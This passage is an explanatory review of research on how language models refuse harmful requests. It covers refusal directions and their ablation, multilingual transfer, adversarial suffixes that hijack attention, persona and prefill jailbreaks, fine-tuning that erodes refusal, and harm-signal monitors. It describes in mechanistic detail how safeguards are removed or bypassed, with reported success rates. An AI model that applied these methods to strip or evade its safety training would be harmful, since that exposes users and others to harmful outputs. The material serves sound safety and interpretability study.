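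Parts of a model that detect harmful instructions well don't always control refusal. Wei and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2 7B's attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Probes on more than half of the heads could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of ability, deleting the best-scoring heads removed refusal less effectively than deleting weights chosen for their effect on refusals. Wu and colleagues had more success using probes to find an attack, perhaps because they looked at neurons, which are smaller and more specialized.

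The signal also predates safety training. Four of the Qwen3 models have public base versions, trained to predict text but not yet to refuse, and in all four the same neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. In three of them, the neuron responded to the harmful words themselves, whereas after training it responded at the tokens that follow the request, just before the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues found a similar result for the refusal direction in four base models.

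Training a model to refuse therefore seems to connect refusal to an existing signal for harmful content. Kazemi and colleagues found further evidence for this when they measured the neurons' responses to 20,000 samples of ordinary text. In most of the Qwen3 models, the neuron responded most strongly to sexually explicit material, but changing its activation removed refusal for many other kinds of request. The neuron may respond to a narrower subject than the name "refusal neuron" suggests.

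### Evidence of other routes to refusal

A model may have another mechanism for refusing that the tests did not activate, even when adding a direction causes refusals and removing it stops them.

Permanently editing Llama-2 to stop it from refusing worked much less well when the model had its usual system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's system prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% of the requests with its system prompt and 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen 7B barely changed, answering 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without.

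The wording of the system prompts doesn't explain the difference. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content and Qwen's does not, but Qwen 7B still answered 75.5% of requests when the researchers gave it Llama-2's prompt. Across 12 system prompts tested on both models, attack success averaged 30.0% in Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

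The edited weights cannot write along the refusal direction, so the refusals that returned with the system prompt must have reached the output another way. These refusals do not protect against an attacker who holds the weights, because the attacker can leave out the system prompt. But they show that the direction is a bottleneck only under certain conditions, and that in one family of models a developer could restore much of the refusal behaviour with a system prompt alone.

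Training can also get around a bottleneck that the developer has protected. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusal in Llama-2 7B, then fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. With only 10 training examples, freezing 48% of the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 34%. With 50 examples, attack success was 91% with or without freezing. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safeguards.

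In November 2026, Young removed refusal directions from five recent open-weight models and their predecessors, then tested them on 972 harmful prompts. The refusal that remained in the newer models ranged from 1 percentage point lower than in their predecessors to 37 points higher, and only the increase in the OLMo family clearly exceeded the variation between runs. A model may keep more refusal because it spreads refusal over more directions, or because its later layers rebuild part of the lost signal. Other studies have found that later layers can compensate for a removed component, but Young did not measure whether this happened.

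### One direction across 14 languages

The experiments described so far mostly used English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Thai and Yoruba. They computed a refusal direction from the English prompts and ablated it while models from four families answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language.

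In three models, ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance close to 90% or above in nearly all the languages. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai cut compliance to near zero in most of them. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. A developer who strengthens refusal using English prompts, or an attacker who removes it, can therefore expect much of the effect to carry over to other languages.

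Yoruba was the exception, because a refusal direction is of limited use in a language where the model has barely learned to refuse. Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages.

These translations also help test whether a user's text can move the same signal. Edits cannot test this, but translating a request changes only the text. When Wang and colleagues plotted the models' activations, the harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmful requests they refused and the harmless ones. They then took the difference between the average activations for answered and refused harmful requests. Adding this difference to the activations for refused requests made the models answer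 20–70% of them, and subtracting it from the activations for answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

This suggests that translation sometimes works as a jailbreak by weakening the signal that triggers refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker signal to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their measurements don't fully support that explanation. Llama-3.1-8B separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, with scores of 0.32 and 0.22 compared with 0.50 in English, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Arditi and colleagues found clearer evidence that a prompt's text can weaken the signal. In a small Qwen model, one adversarial suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests.

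## Experiments that count how many directions refusal uses

A single direction can switch refusal on and off, but researchers have since found many others that can do the same. Refusal is still a bottleneck if all these directions feed into a single threshold, but not if each can trigger refusal separately.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalized any change that ablation caused in answers to harmless requests.

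The optimized directions worked better than the difference of averages for both operators and attackers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, adding them caused refusals more reliably, and subtracting them removed refusal more effectively on average. Ablating the optimized direction also did less damage, lowering Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with 52.8 for the difference of averages. Some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to removing refusal therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

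Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that work. A concept cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

where the basis vectors b are at right angles to one another and every direction in the cone controls refusal. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions they sampled worked poorly as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

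A five-dimensional cone doesn't give a model five independent safeguards, because many directions can feed the same threshold. Suppose a model refuses when its readings along two directions add up to more than 5, and a harmful request scores 4 on each. Ablating either direction leaves a total of 4, so the model answers. Ablating any of the infinitely many directions between them leaves even less. Adding 6 along any of these directions makes the model refuse a request that scores zero on both.

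### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

Ablating one direction leaves the activation's component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer. That component can still fall in later layers, because they compute their contributions from the edited activation. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a direction perpendicular to the ordinary refusal direction and tracked both on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

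They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing and still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the ordinary direction. Ablating several ordinary directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

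This is good evidence that refusal has some separate parts. Ablating the first of these independent directions made the model answer only about 36% of harmful requests, so the model often still refused after losing one part. But the search may have missed other parts, because it favoured directions with the same effect as the ordinary refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues had used that direction to produce the example refusals and answers that guided the optimization.

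### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and crime, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on treating it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

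Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set held 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. After steering, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the score of a model that refuses everything, so steering made Gemma refuse more often but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steering this strong could hide differences between the directions, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

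The directions did change the wording of the responses. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced responses stressing that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Ablation gave a less uniform result. The table shows the share of refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
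|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mix of all 11 kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The 11 directions could be distinct and still share a component that controls whether the model refuses, which would explain why adding any of them works but ablating one often doesn't. Suppose each direction combines this shared component with its own component that controls the wording, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, with the shared component. Adding one moves the activation 71% as far along the shared component as adding the shared component itself, so a push about 1.4 times as strong makes up the difference. Ablating one removes only half of a signal that lies along the shared component, and the remaining half may be enough to cause refusal. Averaging all 11 directions cancels most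 of their individual components, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared component, and ablating the average removes 92% of the signal.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, and found signs that the different kinds of refusal share a component. Some features recurred across the different kinds, while others appeared in only one or a few.

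The exact ablation figures deserve caution, though. Ablating the direction from general safety prompts removed only 14% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals in the same model with a similar method. Joad and colleagues report that ablating their safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on the non-safety kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the table.

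### How many dimensions control needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026) measured how many directions one must edit together to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the number of dimensions at which control stops improving, both when adding directions to cause refusal and when ablating them to remove it. Answers counted as successes only if they remained coherent. The team tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

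One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement. Different ways of extracting the direction worked about equally well, except principal component analysis, which gave effective control in Qwen but not in Llama. This method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before extracting patterns. That average is the usual refusal direction, so subtracting it may have removed the most useful signal.

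Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to harm by instructing the models to refuse every request. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Ablation was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Ablating the safety direction also had little effect on these refusals, although it still worked when the models were told to refuse only harmful requests. A blanket instruction to refuse therefore seems to work through a different mechanism from safety training.

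Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from prompts, before the model had answered, but took the general directions from the end of completed answers. By then, the activation may reflect what the model has just written more than its choice to refuse. General directions from an earlier position might work better, so it is too early to conclude that this route needs more than five dimensions.

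### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. In a chat prompt, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request and mark where the model's answer should begin. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then answered it. At the last formatting token, they clustered by whether the model then refused. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

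Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. When the request was harmless, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce that word. The "No" is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may promote negative words whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that this direction may elicit refusal words without representing a decision to decline, in a discussion under their post on the forum LessWrong.

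Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that reads the harm signal, so it can keep working when a jailbreak suppresses only refusal. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks in their test, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Other jailbreaks suppress the harm signal too. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B on successful jailbreak prompts.

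| How the jailbreak works | Harm signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguises the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A monitor that detects harm in the prompt would probably catch the persona jailbreaks and miss the other two kinds. With the rewritten requests, the refusal signal was active and the model still answered, which is evidence against the claim that attacks always work by suppressing refusal. However, this signal was measured in a late layer, where the two directions are nearly at right angles. They largely overlap in the middle layers, so the attack may have taken effect before they separated.

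Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the signal was strong for the persona and rewriting jailbreaks and weaker for the code jailbreak. A developer could therefore catch some attacks by monitoring the answer as well as the prompt, provided the user doesn't see the answer until the check is complete.

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The model processes tokens in order, so the attack can't change its activations at the end of the prompt, including the refusal signal there. The attack must therefore defeat refusal at a later token. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that one such attack cut Qwen2.5 7B's refusals from 98% to 24%, while a probe at the last prompt token still separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Like other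 external filters, monitors that use such probes protect only hosted models.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to settle on refusing or complying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four of these models by generating several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers were scored from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the chain of thought almost completely determined the outcome, as the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.045 for answers to the same prompt but only 0.003 for answers that also shared a chain.

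In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought sometimes determined whether the model complied. For one harmful prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the chain opened by treating the request as something to work out, and zero when it opened by noting that someone was asking for it. Refusal in this model can therefore pass through a bottleneck in its written reasoning as well as in its activations.

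Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, but ablating either made all four models comply more often. On 487 held-out prompts, ablating the chain-of-thought direction cut gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5%. A prompt counts as refused only if its average compliance score is below 0.4, so partly compliant answers may not count as refusals, and the rate can overstate how completely ablation removes refusal. On 24 prompts that all four models had refused, the average score after the same ablation was only 0.52.

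Ablation also reduced these models' abilities more. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had measured an average loss of less than 1% in ordinary chat models. The tests differed, and harder ones may be more sensitive to damage. But ablating the end-of-prompt direction also raised the share of responses to the 24 prompts that gpt-oss-20b failed to finish from 2.4% to 39.9%. Refusal may be harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models, in which case hijacking them through a single direction would do more damage to that ability.

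### How prompts and judges change the count

The number of refusal directions a study finds depends partly on what it counts as refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. They used a sparse autoencoder to remove 250 features linked to questions about the model itself, then scored the answers to such questions in two ways.

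Refusals fell from 100% to 35% when measured by a classifier based on word sequences, but the change was much smaller when a language model judged the answers. Formal refusals then fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections, which avoid the question without openly refusing, rose from 35% to 50%. Only the remaining 10% of answers were neither. The classifier's result suggests that the direction controls whether the model refuses, but the judge's result suggests that it mainly controls how the model refuses.

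For harmful requests, by contrast, removing the features linked to harm reduced formal refusals from 100% to 70%. Only 5% of the answers became deflections, and the other 25% were neither formal refusals nor deflections. The experiment used 20 prompts of each kind, so one answer accounts for five percentage points.

Khindkar and Povarova also changed the style of refusal, which they call its register, by adding the harmful-request direction when Gemma was asked about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of these questions, but the rate of words and phrases about danger or harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding a random vector of the same size produced a rate of about 1 to 2. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

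The prompts used to compute a direction can matter more than the judge. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) compares two sets of harmless prompts in Qwen 3.5 2B. General prompts on unrelated topics yielded directions at six layers whose removal made the model answer all ten harmful test requests. When the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, removing the directions never made the model answer more than one request.

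Petrov argues that matching the topics cancels most of the difference between the two sets, leaving too little for an edit to have any effect. But standard ablation scales every direction to length one, so a small difference shouldn't by itself weaken the edit, although noise could distort the difference's direction more. Another possible explanation is that refusal in this model depends partly on the topic, which matched prompts cancel out. Kazemi and colleagues' finding that some refusal neurons respond most strongly to sexual content would fit that explanation, but ten test requests on one small model are too few to settle the question.

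## Experiments with adversarial suffixes

Most of the experiments so far edited a model's internals, but users of a hosted model can only write text. Adversarial suffixes are a good test of whether text can affect the same bottleneck, because researchers can change the suffix while keeping the harmful request the same.

The suffixes in these experiments mostly come from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding tokens that make a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Because the search needs the model's weights, someone attacking a hosted model this way has to find a suffix on an open-weight model and hope it also works on the target.

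### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix that defeats refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the answer and the refusal direction. The similarity was high with no suffix and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions.

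They traced the fall to the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix in place, these heads attended to the suffix instead of the harmful request, and so wrote much less along the direction.

The experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows that text can suppress the signal that directional ablation removes. But they tested one suffix in one small model, which they acknowledge can't show how common the mechanism is. They also didn't restore the refusal signal with the suffix in place to see whether the model would refuse again. They cite an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. The two results are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues later argued.

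A comparison elsewhere in Arditi and colleagues' paper suggests that suffixes don't all work the same way. The table shows attack success on HarmBench with each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Refusal direction removed from the weights | Suffixes meant for all requests | Suffixes optimized for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
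| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

General suffixes succeeded about as often as the edit in all five models, as expected if both act on the same signal. The similar rates don't prove this, because the two attacks may have succeeded on different requests. In the Llama-2 models, where the system prompt restores much of the refusal that the edit removes, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded far more often than the edit. These suffixes may also suppress the second route to refusal, or they may push the activation along the refusal direction below zero, whereas ablation only sets it to zero.

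### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined many more suffixes. They generated 1,200 on Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20–60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

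The researchers first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the answer. In a chat prompt, the suffix sits between the request and the formatting tokens that precede the answer. Information can pass between token positions only through attention, so the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to different later parts of the text in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking the path to the formatting tokens made nearly all of the jailbreaks fail, while blocking other paths stopped them only occasionally. Even when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening to the answer, blocking the path to the formatting tokens stopped over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than get the model to say "Sure".

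They then ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The formatting tokens are thus a positional bottleneck, a few places in the text that the attack has to pass through.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last one into contributions from each part of the prompt. If y is the total output and s is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's dominance is

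(s · y) / (y · y)

The dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance score of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has a score of 4/16, or 0.25.

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written instructions to comply. They also nearly eliminated the contribution of the harmful request. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma and 0.62 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The relationship also appeared among attacks the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of the attacks succeeding.

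Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding both to strengthen the attack and to defend against it. They searched for suffixes that would also draw more attention from the formatting tokens, and these suffixes worked on more requests. For the defence, they reduced each of the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens to a tenth of its strength. The last two columns of the table show how the defence affected scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

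| Model | Average universality, ordinary and attention-seeking suffixes | Attack success, without and with the defence | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% and 20.9% | 60.0% and 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% and 38.6% | 60.0% and 16.3% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% and 9.5% | 60.0% and 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

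The starting success rate was 60% because the researchers chose the prompts to produce that rate. They had also found the suffixes on undefended models, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against suffixes optimized to get past it. Even so, the bottleneck helps the developer here. The attack depends on a few strong links, so damping them stops most attacks with little loss of ability.

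It is less clear whether the attention bottleneck and the refusal direction are parts of one mechanism. Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but not whether the contribution lowers refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that suppressing the request moves activations away from harm-related directions, but they leave the link to specific directions for later work. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes change several safety-related features at the last token before the answer. Across models, activations moved toward features such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets, so the effect isn't confined to refusal.

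The attention account may also depend on where the adversarial tokens are. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed them before the request instead of after it. In successful attacks on a Llama model, most layers still attended more to the request than to the adversarial tokens. However, the paper measured attention from the opening words of the answer, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it from the formatting tokens, so the results don't directly conflict.

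Other jailbreaks also take effect before the answer begins. Chua and colleagues found that with persona and rewriting jailbreaks, a strong refusal signal appeared while the model was answering, but too late to change how it answered.

### Ten thousand suffixes on each of four models

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, those that suppress it more should succeed more often. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a person's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

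They defined three quantities, all measured at the end of the instruction:

- *Refusal connectivity* is the request's reading along the refusal direction before adding a suffix.
- *Suffix push* is how far the suffix lowers that reading.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the three-number model from the theory section, the harmful request (3, 3, 3) had a reading of 5, and the model refused above 3. Suppose a suffix moves the activation to (4, 0, 1), which has a reading of 2. The refusal connectivity is the original reading, 5, and the suffix push is the drop in the reading, 3. The rest of the movement is (2, −1, 0), so the orthogonal shift is √5, or about 2.2. The model now answers because the push lowered the reading below 3, while the orthogonal shift had no effect on the reading.

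Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each quantity relates to the odds of a successful jailbreak. A coefficient b means that raising a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^b when the other quantities are at their averages. The regression also allowed for unmeasured differences in how often particular requests and suffixes succeed. The variance figures below include only the variance explained by the measured quantities (the regression's fixed effects).

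| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by all three | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by semantic similarity alone | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Suffix push, or how far a suffix lowers the refusal signal, was the strongest predictor of success in every model but Vicuna, where the request's own refusal signal mattered more. In Qwen, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. Semantic similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was made for explained at most 4.8% of the variance. A suffix's success on a new request therefore depends much more on its push than on the request's topic.

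This is far stronger evidence than a single suffix would provide, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. A suffix that suppressed a second refusal direction would add to the orthogonal shift, but so would every irrelevant change to the activation, and the shift's coefficient could therefore be small even if the effect were real. Other mechanisms could matter most in Llama 3.2, where the three quantities account for only a fifth of the variance.

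Regression also can't establish that the push causes the success, so Ball and colleagues tested whether increasing the push would produce more jailbreaks. In Llama 3.2, a stronger push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% at best. When they reworded requests, versions with higher refusal readings tended to be harder to jailbreak (correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2). Both effects were in the expected direction but small.

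Suffixes transferred poorly between models, which matters to an attacker who can't search for suffixes on the target. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models using a fixed set of jailbreaks. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between every pair of models with very similar internal representations, but between only some of the less similar pairs.

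### Why identically trained models have different weak points

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models with the same training data and the same safety training fail on the same jailbreaks. The study used 150 models with one billion parameters each, built from 25 sets of pretraining data. The researchers pretrained three models on each set, varying only the random seed, which controls a model's initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each pretrained model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

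Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which were written rather than optimized as suffixes. They measured how often each prompt got past each model's refusals, then correlated those rates between models, correcting for the noise in rates based on only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
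| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of cases when the models shared a run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. Repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware barely made the models' weak points more similar (correlation 0.844), so even tiny numerical differences during training seem to be enough to change them.

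The difference is smaller than the title suggests. The top 10% of prompts for one model were still about 93% as effective on a model from another run. The automated judge was also unreliable. In an audit, it counted 55% of the answers as non-refusals, while human labellers counted 30%. But human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run agreed more closely.

Despite these differences, Chang and colleagues found much the same refusal mechanism in all 12 models they examined. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it answered from an average of 26% to 94%, according to the judge. Directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, and ablating another run's direction had no effect, because each run arranges its activation space differently, much as two maps of one city can have north pointing different ways. After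 the researchers rotated one model's space to line up with another's, a direction taken from one model had on average 90% of the effect of the other's own.

How strongly a prompt registers along the refusal direction differs between models. Suppose two models both refuse when the reading is above 3. One jailbreak gives a reading of 2 in the first model and 4 in the second, so it works only on the first. Another gives 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so it works only on the second. Removing the refusal direction would make both models answer both prompts. Models that share a bottleneck can therefore be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

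Chang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the readings. In one model, lowering the reading on every prompt by two standard deviations raised the rate of non-refusals from 48% to 74%, and raising the reading by the same amount cut the rate to 21%. They then took pairs of models from different runs, put their readings on a common scale, and set one model's reading on each prompt to match the other's. The edit changed one number per prompt, at one layer, from the end of the prompt onward. The two models would correlate at about 0.82 if the edit had no effect, and at about 0.98, like two models from the same run, if it removed the whole difference. Over 12 pairings, the edit closed 49% of that gap. Giving the readings to the wrong prompts made the models less alike.

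This is the best causal evidence that written jailbreaks work partly by lowering the refusal signal, but it comes from small models trained on one set of data. Half of the gap also remains, which could come from refusal signals elsewhere in the model or from a route that doesn't involve the refusal direction. Changing the reading at an earlier layer and position closed only 3% of the gap, so the result depends on where the signal is measured.

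## Experiments on how fine-tuning removes refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can remove refusal for every later request, even when nobody intends it, whereas an adversarial suffix lowers the refusal signal for one request at a time. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small set of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary data could too. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered requests it had been refusing. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found with harmless data at up to about 55 percentage points.

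### Why harmless examples can remove refusal

A hypothetical model describes each request with two numbers. The first is 1 for every instruction, and the second is 1 only if the instruction is harmful, so a harmless request is (1, 0) and a harmful one is (1, 1). The model multiplies these numbers by the weights (−1, 4), adds the results, and refuses if the total is above zero. It therefore answers harmless requests, which score −1, and refuses harmful ones, which score 3.

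Now someone trains the model to answer harmless requests more readily. Each training step changes only the weights that the request uses, so it subtracts (1, 0). After four steps the weights are (−5, 4). Harmful requests now score −1, and the model answers them. The weight that detects harm is still 4, because training lowered only the weight that both kinds of request share. A single step of training the model to refuse a harmful request restores refusal. It adds (1, 1) to the weights, which raises the score to 1 for harmful requests and to −4 for harmless ones.

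According to an older explanation, fine-tuning on harmless data removes refusal because a minority of the examples have gradients (the weight changes they produce) that resemble those of harmful examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 Alpaca examples. Randomly chosen examples raised attack success to 76.2%, and the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data still raised it to 52.7%. The choice of examples therefore affects how much refusal a model loses, but the loss doesn't depend on that minority.

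Fine-tuning on requests that come close to triggering a refusal may do extra damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote prompts in a benign dataset to make a stock refusal about ten million times more likely, though the chance was still only about 0.02% and the model still answered them. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the rewritten data raised attack success more, and for longer, than training on the comparison datasets did. In the invented model, with its original weights, such a request might be (1, 0.2). Its score of −0.2 is just low enough to get an answer, and training the model to answer it more readily would also reduce the harm weight.

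### Drift toward sensitive weights

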